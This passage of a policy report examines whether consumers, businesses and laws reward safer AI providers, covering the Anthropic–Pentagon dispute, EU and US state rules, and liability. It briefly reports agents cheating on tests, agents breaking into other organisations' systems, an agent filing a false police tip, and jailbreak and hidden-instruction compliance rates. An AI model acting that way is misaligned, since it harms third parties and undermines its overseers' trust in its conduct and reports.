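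Zou interprets the gap as a sign that Claude earns trust through use. But people who already trust Claude may be more likely to start using it, and Zou acknowledges that a single survey can't separate the two explanations. The gap also comes more from Claude's weak reputation among non-users than from unusual trust among its users. 54% of non-users put ChatGPT in their top three, and its gap was 24 points, so about 78% of its users did. Claude's users therefore trust Claude about as much as ChatGPT's users trust ChatGPT.

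### What consumers say they would pay for

To find out what people would pay for privacy, Zou had each respondent choose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in price, whether people at the provider would read the conversations, whether the provider would train its models on them, and whether answers would contain sponsored content. Each extra dollar a month made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan, while a promise that no human would read their conversations made them 11.6 points more likely. By comparing each feature's effect with that of price, Zou estimated that people would pay $11.20 a month for that promise, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training.

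Respondents valued privacy from human readers at $9.45 a month for tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. Even so, they gave price as the main reason for 38% of their choices, more than any other factor.

People's past behavior suggests that they place a lower value on privacy. More than 80% of respondents were concerned about how providers used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Knowing this was associated with using 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats, while an extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. Some people who would pay for privacy may therefore not know how much privacy they currently get.

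None of the features in Zou's experiment made the model less likely to harm anyone. A preference for privacy may even work against safety, because human review is one way a provider can catch people who misuse its model. Zou's question didn't distinguish routine reading from the review of suspicious requests. If people dislike both, many customers would pay to avoid a provider's thorough investigations of misuse.

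Other experiments also find that people care about privacy, at least when someone clearly promises it. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that no data leak would occur. On average they bid close to what the label was worth in avoided losses, and those who used the personalised AI bid more than it was worth to them. The paper notes that few real labels could remove all uncertainty this way. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) offered 1,989 Americans different AI services for tasks from studying to romance. Both privacy and price affected people's interest, which rose sharply when a service was free.

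In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), participants said they wouldn't give a chatbot access to their email, search history or devices in exchange for better service, even a subscription worth $200 a month. Yet many of them had discussed their health, finances or legal problems with ChatGPT despite doubting how private those conversations were.

Trust in AI seems to affect whether people pay more than how much they pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI to take over various tasks. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work and $2 for mental health and emotional support. A one-unit increase in trust was associated with 52% higher odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee, which would raise the share of willing people from, for example, 50% to about 60%. Among those willing to pay something, trust had no clear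 relation to the amount. In the theory of vertical differentiation, the safer firm charges a higher price. If the survey results apply to individual providers, a trusted provider would gain more customers but couldn't necessarily charge each of them more.

Consumers may also keep using a product they distrust. *AI chatbots* (2026), a US and UK survey by the security company F-Secure, found that 83.9% of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots but still used them every week. Among non-users, 51.4% said even a strong security guarantee wouldn't change their minds.

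None of these experiments measures how much more people would pay for a model that is less likely to help an attacker. A larger experiment is unlikely to measure this either. In *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, Lee and Yang (2026) planned to ask about 5,000 Americans to choose between assistants that differed in features such as provider type, performance and price, but their registered plan doesn't list safety as one of those features.

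### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's contract

In February 2026, consumers could act on their views when Anthropic and the US military fell out over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had been the first AI company to gain approval for the Pentagon's classified systems, in late 2024. Until around the time of the dispute, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

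In July 2025, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack targets by itself (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

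In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. It believed Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for how much surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth also told Anthropic the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

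Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described much the same limits, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, Altman later wrote that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement and promised to amend the contract to exclude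 domestic surveillance of US citizens.

It is therefore unclear how much the two companies' limits differed in substance. Consumers knew that one company had publicly refused the government and that the other had taken its place.

### How consumers reacted and whether it lasted

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports data on ChatGPT and Claude from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday, February 28, nearly four times as many Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app as on the day before. Over the four days to March 3, daily uninstalls averaged about three times their level of the previous 30 days. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on February 27 and by another 51% on February 28. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store that Saturday, and on March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. *Claude dethrones ChatGPT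 as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026) reports that an Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers.

These percentages make the damage to OpenAI look larger than it was. ChatGPT's US downloads rose 14% on Friday, then fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, which left them about 6% below Thursday's level. Daily US users of the app were down 2% from a week earlier, although visits to the website were down 17%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. On March 2, daily users worldwide grew by 10% for Claude and 3% for ChatGPT. If ChatGPT also had 60 times as many daily users, it gained about 18 times as many that day as Claude did.

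Claude kept its new users and gained more. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly reports by Apptopia, another analytics firm, estimates each app's share of the people who use a chatbot app on a given day. Claude's share rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March and 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% in January to 38.7% in March and 38.1% in April. By June, Apptopia found that Claude's users were more engaged than ChatGPT's and that Claude's heaviest users spent over two hours a day in the app.

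*Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission fits its market better than critics had assumed. But Claude was already growing quickly. It had climbed from 124th place in the App Store on January 28, helped by Super Bowl ads that mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Its share of daily users rose from 1.5% in January to about 4% in February, nearly all of it before the refusal. The share grew about 2.7 times that month, slightly more than the 2.5 times in March. Apptopia concluded that better products and advertising explained most of Claude's success, and noted that the rate at which people abandoned the app had been falling for seven months.

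The uninstalls are better evidence that some people acted on principle. An improvement to Claude might persuade someone to download it, but it wouldn't make so many people delete ChatGPT on the same day. ChatGPT's share of daily users also fell faster for a while. It fell by about 1.7 percentage points a month between September and January, 3.3 a month between January and March, and only 0.6 in April. So OpenAI may have lost a few points of its US share because of the dispute, but ChatGPT kept growing worldwide, and its apps passed 1 billion monthly users in May, according to The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds*.

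The boycott is unusual because the people who joined it were mostly reacting to harm that others would suffer, while in theory buyers pay only to avoid harm to themselves. But switching from one free app to another takes little effort, so the boycott doesn't show that many people would pay to protect strangers. The uses that Anthropic refused were also widely reported and easy to understand, unlike the results of a test for biological risks.

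### How the government and the courts responded

Unlike the boycotters, the government punished Anthropic for its limits. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department of War had relied on two laws. Section 3252 deals with the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, while section 4713 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

In March, the California court hearing the case about section 3252 and the orders of February 27 blocked the government's actions. On August 27, it ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, though the department was free to choose another supplier. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of changing or shutting down a model once the department had installed it. It also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, a senior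 official had written to Amodei about their contract talks, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

The section 4713 case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the matter (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). After Anthropic won in California, the government argued in a filing that the ruling didn't affect the other designation, which involved a different law (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026) describes disagreement within the administration over the company that September.

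On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), giving two main reasons. First, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for instance, the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem Anthropic then worked to fix. Second, a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The court held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

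Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed several earlier decisions that favoured the government. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

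If the decision survives, providers that want to sell to the US military will have a reason to train their models to refuse fewer requests. Hegseth had already told the department in January to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. A provider could sell the military a less restricted version and keep its usual limits for everyone else, as Anthropic had partly done before the dispute.

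The military contract mattered little to Anthropic's finances. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $50 million per half-year, which is 0.3% of the $16.3 billion Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. The greater threat was that the government would also drive away other customers. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

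### Why businesses choose a provider

More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the designation and expressed fear or confusion about being associated with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. These firms were worried about what the government, often their own customer, might do to them, and had no new evidence about Claude's safety.

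Most business customers seem to have stayed. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that in September the company still received more than half of what businesses pay to connect their software to a model. Anthropic's securities filing is stronger evidence that its sales are large, but it doesn't show why customers buy.

Anthropic comes first, OpenAI second and Google third in both Menlo's ranking and the Safety Index. This is weak evidence that businesses reward safety, because two rankings of three companies would match by chance one time in six. In Zou's survey of consumers, Anthropic ranks last of the three. If a good safety record were enough to attract customers, Anthropic should do well with consumers too, unless businesses know or care much more about safety than consumers do.

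Zou's data on individual tasks point to coding instead. Claude is the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, compared with 39% for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini, even though it is the main assistant of only 7% of users overall. Its share is much lower for companionship. People who chose not to use AI most often cited distrust for companionship, concern about their data for personal advice, and cost for coding. Claude therefore does best at a task where trust isn't the main obstacle. But Zou surveyed individuals, and companies may choose differently.

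Coding ability and safety also overlap. A company that lets an agent edit its software wants one that doesn't delete files or fake a test result, and Anthropic's newest models rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests. But OpenAI's newest models cheated even less, so low cheating can't by itself explain why businesses would spend more on Claude. Anthropic has most likely grown because its models are good at coding, and reliability is part of what makes them good. Demand for reliability gives a provider a reason to prevent faults its customers will notice, but not necessarily to spend money on preventing a pandemic or a cyberattack on someone else.

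Distribution also affects which assistant people use. Only 8% of Copilot's users pay for it themselves, while 20% have a plan from their employer or school. For Claude, the figures are 23% and 11%. An employer that already buys Microsoft's office software may add Copilot without comparing it closely with other assistants.

Transparency seems to bring providers little revenue from selling access to models. Enterprise-focused companies such as IBM and Writer disclose more than the large laboratories, but according to Menlo's figures, all providers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive at most 5% of spending on model access. Transparency may still help IBM and Writer win particular customers, and they may earn more from finished applications or consulting, which the estimate excludes.

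Contracts between private companies are mostly confidential, so the best-documented example of a large organisation vetting an AI provider is the US government's vetting of Anthropic before the dispute. A military agency investigated Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret security clearance. Claude was also certified at the highest federal cloud-security levels for unclassified data. The Department of War and the cloud companies that host Claude tested each new version before approving it, comparing its answers with those of people and other models.

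A careful buyer can therefore learn a lot about a model. But the government mainly wanted to know whether Claude would keep government data secure and do its tasks well. In a contract term about Anthropic's own restrictions, the government asked for fewer of them. Private companies in regulated industries may have similar priorities. Cohere installs models on customers' own machines, which protects the customers' data but doesn't make the models harder to misuse.

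### The demand for cheap open models

The popularity of open-weight models shows how much price matters. Menlo's estimates of these models' shares of use and spending imply that businesses pay five or six times as much to use closed models the same amount. By the same calculation, closed models cost about ten times as much per token on average on the OpenRouter marketplace in late November. These averages mix large and small models, so the price gap between equally capable models may be smaller.

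Chinese companies, led by Moonshot AI, receive most of what American businesses spend on open models. Consumers have shown much less interest. In Zou's survey, 9.7% of users had tried DeepSeek in the past month, and only 0.6% made it their main assistant. Low prices matter less to consumers because the leading assistants have free versions, and about two-thirds of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. A software company that processes millions of documents can't rely on a free version, so a lower price per token saves it a lot of money.

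US government tests have found serious weaknesses in some of these models. In an evaluation published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in September 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad, and DeepSeek has since released newer models. But open models also did badly in Gray Swan's cheating test in December 2026.

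Businesses that buy these models may still care about safety. A company that uses one to sort customer emails by topic loses nothing if the model would also help a stranger write malware, because no stranger has access to it. The company might also spend some of the money it saves on its own safety checks. If it runs the model on its own machines, the provider can't read its data, and consumers in Zou's experiment valued that kind of protection most.

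Many customers can use both a careful provider and a cheap one. In Zou's survey, about 43% of users deliberately used different assistants for different tasks, and business leaders report that their organisations use several providers. A bank could use Claude to write its payment software and a cheap Chinese model to summarise news articles. If many firms do this, safer and less safe providers could both grow by selling to the same customers.

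## Do laws and liability widen the gap between providers or close it?

Customers mainly pay for safety that protects them, so preventing harm to other people is largely a job for the law. Governments can use minimum standards, mandatory disclosure, voluntary codes and liability, which differ in how they affect the gap between safer and less safe providers.

### How each instrument affects the gap

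A minimum safety standard narrows the gap between providers because those below it must improve or leave the market. Suppose four providers have safety levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a new law requires 50. If the lower two improve just enough to comply, the gap between the worst and the best falls from 60 points to 30. If they leave instead, it falls to 20, but customers have only two providers left.

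A safety standard can also reduce the profit of a provider that already meets it. In the earlier example of two competing providers, the leader offered a safety level of 1 and the rival chose 0.57. If a law forced the rival up to 0.8, their products would be more alike and they would compete harder on price. The leader's price would fall from 0.25 to 0.125 and its profit from 0.146 to 0.078. The example assumes that safety costs nothing to provide, and a leader might lose less if compliance raised its rival's costs.

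Mandatory disclosure makes providers more alike in transparency, because the secretive ones have to publish. But it can widen the gap in safety. Once buyers see which models are less safe, those who care about safety can switch to safer ones and pay more for them, which makes a two-tier market more profitable. Disclosure may instead narrow the gap if the least safe providers improve to avoid embarrassment.

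A voluntary code lets providers sort themselves. Like a safety seal, it tells outsiders something only if careless providers find signing too costly.

Liability makes a provider pay for harm it causes. In the earlier example, a safer model costs $5 more a month and prevents $2 of harm to the buyer and $8 to other people. If those people always won compensation from the provider, the safer model would be cheaper to sell, because it would save the provider $8 in compensation. If they won a quarter of the time, it would save the provider $2 on average and earn at most $2 extra from the buyer. That total of $4 is less than the extra $5 the model costs.

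### The rules at the end of 2026

The EU AI Act has the widest coverage. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 to any provider that offers such a model in the EU. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and firms that build on it. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

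Three US states have passed laws on frontier models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) found that Illinois largely copied its law from those of California and New York. The laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary.

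| Rule | Who has to comply | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties for the most advanced | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; risk assessment and incident reports for the most advanced | EU AI Office; fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers, mostly large ones | Published safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
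| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (mostly from January 2027) | Much the same | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit; audit and framework duties start in 2028 | Attorney general; same fines as New York |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Internal controls, a safety team, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |

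None of these rules sets a level of safety that a model must reach. The EU comes closest by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify by how much. The state laws mostly require disclosure.

The maximum fines are much larger in the EU than in Illinois. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $90 million a day, so the Illinois maximum for a first violation equals about 16 minutes of sales. Under the EU Act, a company with $30 billion in annual revenue could be fined $900 million, but the EU could not impose such fines until August 2, 2026. About three weeks after that date, the European Commission sent several companies formal questions about their safety practices, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised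 the enforcement as too weak.

### How disclosure laws can punish the careful

The state laws let each large developer write its own safety framework and then require the developer to follow it. In Illinois, a developer that doesn't risks a fine, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. This makes promises more credible, but it also makes precise promises riskier. Suppose one provider promises to delay a release if attackers get past its safeguards in more than 1% of tests, and another promises to "take appropriate measures". If both find a rate of 3%, the first must delay or break the law, while the second can go ahead. Providers might then all publish equally vague frameworks, which would make them look equally safe even if they weren't.

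The Illinois audit could help. From 2028, an outside auditor with access to unredacted material must assess the developer's internal controls and recommend improvements. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. But the audit compares each company mainly with its own framework, so two companies could both pass while accepting very different risks.

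Incident reporting has a similar weakness. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. A provider that monitors its agents closely will therefore have more to report, and sooner, than one that rarely checks. Even the leading companies have been slow to notice incidents. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026), one of Anthropic's agents filled in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, which the company apparently discovered months later while searching old logs.

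### Who signed the European Code

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signers could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

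The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, and lists xAI separately because xAI signed only the safety chapter. The table compares the companies on the AI Safety Index.

| Provider | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord | Safety Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All | Signed | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | All | Signed | 2.28 |
| Google | All | Signed | 2.01 |
| Meta | None | Signed | 1.32 |
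| Z.ai | None | Not signed | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | None | Not signed | 0.87 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed, through its owner SpaceX | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | None | Not signed | 0.47 |
| Mistral | All | Not signed | 0.33 |

The companies that signed everything include the three with the best safety scores, Anthropic among them, and the one with the worst, Mistral. Meta signed nothing but scores four times as high as Mistral, so buyers can't rely on a signature as a sign of safety.

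The companies' stated reasons explain some of this. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), so its objection wasn't to the safety chapter. Mistral, a French company with many European customers, may have had more to gain from good relations with European regulators.

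A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, show by other means that it does. Signing is therefore mostly a choice about how to prove compliance, which makes it a weak test of how much a company cares about safety. The safety chapter also requires little of most signers, because it is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, has signed the whole Code, but that is almost no evidence of how it would handle a model that could help design a weapon.

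There is little evidence so far that signing the Code changed what companies do. Wan and colleagues found that signers were slightly more transparent, but they scored models from about May 2025, before the Code existed, so the difference may have existed before companies signed. xAI signed the safety chapter in July 2025. Almost a year later, the Safety Index reviewers gave it a D for its safety framework and a D- for risk assessment. Mistral got an F for both. It may be too early to judge the Code by these grades, because the Commission gave signers time to adopt the Code's measures and couldn't yet fine anyone when the institute collected its evidence.

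The lighter scrutiny promised to signers isn't obvious yet either. OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed, and Meta, which didn't, all received the Commission's questions in August 2026, according to an MLex report cited by Uuk. The number of signers has also fallen, from about 26 on the first day, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), to 21 on the Commission's later list. The large companies that Euronews named are still on it.

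### A pledge that was easy to sign

The White House Accord attracted a different set of companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the whole European Code, attended the event but didn't sign. Meta signed the Accord but not the whole Code, and *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had helped shape the Accord. Companies may sign pledges they helped write, or pledges from sponsors they most need to please, and neither reason has much to do with how safe their models are.

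Companies that sign the Accord pledge to build strong internal controls, put a dedicated team in charge of them, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to review the results. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories already followed several of these practices, so the pledge required little change from the leaders. It may require more from xAI, which had an F for governance on the Safety Index.

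In December, the companies agreed that each would form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so xAI's could be much lower than Anthropic's.

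The Accord may matter more later. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text suggests some of the steps could one day become law. Kahn writes that the administration had strongly implied it would restrict product releases by companies that didn't cooperate. If so, the pledge works partly like a law, but one that companies can't read in advance or easily challenge in court.

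### How a weak standard can lower safety

A government might prefer to regulate the businesses that use AI, since they know what they use it for. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that regulating them can make products less safe if the standard is too low.

In the simplest version of their model, a provider brings an AI model to a safety level β₀, and a downstream firm then raises it to β₁. Revenue equals the final safety level. The provider gets a share δ of it and the firm gets the rest. Each pays a cost equal to the square of what it adds, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive:

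- provider's profit: δβ₁ − β₀²
- firm's profit: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

If the firm and the provider split the revenue equally, the firm does best by adding 0.25 to whatever it receives, and the provider also does best by choosing 0.25. The product ends up at 0.5, and each earns about 0.19.

Now suppose a law requires the firm's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is below the level it already reaches. The provider can then spend nothing on safety, because the firm would rather reach 0.49 by itself than give up the product. The provider still receives half of the revenue, 0.245. The firm does all the safety work and earns almost nothing, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the law.

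The table gives the results for several standards, calculated from these formulas with the revenue still split equally.

| Minimum standard | Provider adds | Firm adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 for the firm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the firm | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
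| 0.49 for the firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the firm | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the provider and 1.00 for the firm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A standard of 0.30 has no effect, because doing nothing would bring the provider only 0.15. A standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Above 0.5, the standard raises safety, and the provider adds just enough to keep the firm from giving up. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, there is always some standard below the unregulated level that lowers safety, as long as both sides get a share of the revenue. In a larger example with one provider and three kinds of downstream use, a standard that applied only to the firms made two of the three products less safe.

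The last row of the table is the most encouraging because safety doubles and both companies earn more when both face standards. They couldn't reach this result by agreement alone. Once the provider had added 0.50, the firm would do better to add only 0.25 and keep the savings. The provider would then earn 0.125, less than it did at the start. With the law in place, the provider can believe the firm's promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation.

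### Why Tsoy's model gives the opposite result

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for downstream firms never reduces anyone's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to how they model costs and to their simpler treatment of bargaining and competition between firms.

One difference between the models is how a firm reacts when the provider invests less. Tsoy's firms make up any shortfall themselves, so a standard below their own target changes nothing. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, without a standard, the firm adds the same 0.25 whatever the provider does, so a provider that cuts back lowers the revenue it shares with the firm. The prospect of losing revenue normally keeps the provider investing, but a standard removes that penalty by forcing the firm to fill the gap.

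The models also differ in when the provider and the firm agree on payment. In Tsoy's model, they bargain after the provider has invested. A stricter standard then makes the provider's work more valuable, because every improvement it has already made saves the firm money, and the provider can charge for part of that saving. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on their shares before the provider invests, so the provider can't charge more for a safer model later.

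Tsoy's timing fits ordinary sales of access better, since providers usually set an AI model's price when they release it. The other model's timing fits a long partnership in which the two companies set their shares before the provider builds its next AI model. In Tsoy's model, firms fully make up for a provider's neglect, but they probably can't when the danger comes from deep in the AI model's training. Backfiring is therefore a real risk, but probably only under certain contracts and for certain kinds of harm.

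The frontier laws in Europe and the US mostly avoid the problem by putting duties on the provider. Both models include only one provider, so they can't show how a standard affects the gap between providers. If their logic carries over to a market with several, a weak rule for downstream firms could let a careless provider leave safety to its customers, while a provider that competes on safety would have no reason to cut back on it.

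### The case for strict liability

Under negligence law, a company pays only if the victim shows that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm regardless of how careful it was. Kahn compares this to the liability of a tiger's owner, who in many places must compensate anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions they took.

Whether negligence or strict liability rewards a careful provider more depends on what victims can prove. Suppose a careful provider causes $2 million of harm a year and a careless one $10 million. If courts could always recognise carelessness, negligence law would cost the careful provider nothing and the careless one $10 million. But if victims could prove carelessness in only three cases out of ten, the careless provider would pay $3 million, so being careful would save only $3 million. Strict liability, which doesn't require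 proof of carelessness, would cost them $2 million and $10 million, a difference of $8 million. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest where outsiders can't see how a provider trained and tested its model.

Strict liability gained support in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in several incidents. Porcaro had argued in July that courts should treat advanced AI like other "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting, because some danger remains however careful the company is. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that the rule would move the risk from society to the companies that hope to profit. Senators from both parties have called for civil and even criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants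 Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

The Trump administration also favours liability, but mostly as an alternative to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than regulation. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or whether the developer or the business that deployed an agent is liable for what it does.

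Europe has a similar gap. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Jahangir describes renewed calls in the European Parliament for a replacement. A 2024 EU directive on defective products is due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. But it covers harm to individuals, such as injury, not a company's losses from a cyberattack.

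Kahn mentions three possible drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might push providers into their customers' lines of business. For example, a provider that must pay for any harm a travel agency's chatbot causes may prefer to run the chatbot itself so that it can control how people use it.

### Chatbot deaths and the bankruptcy of Character.AI

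Lawsuits over suicides have tested liability for AI more than incidents involving rogue agents have. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, and Google, which had close ties to the company. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided the case. The parents of a 16-year-old in California filed a similar lawsuit against OpenAI in August 2025.

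After being sued, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause. Even so, these measures are better evidence of a change in conduct than anything that has followed from the European Code.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The company had once been worth more than $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). It isn't clear how much the lawsuits contributed. But the bankruptcy shows a limit of liability, because victims can't collect more than a company has and may have to share that with other creditors. The Florida family had also sued Google, which could pay.

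### What insurers can and can't do

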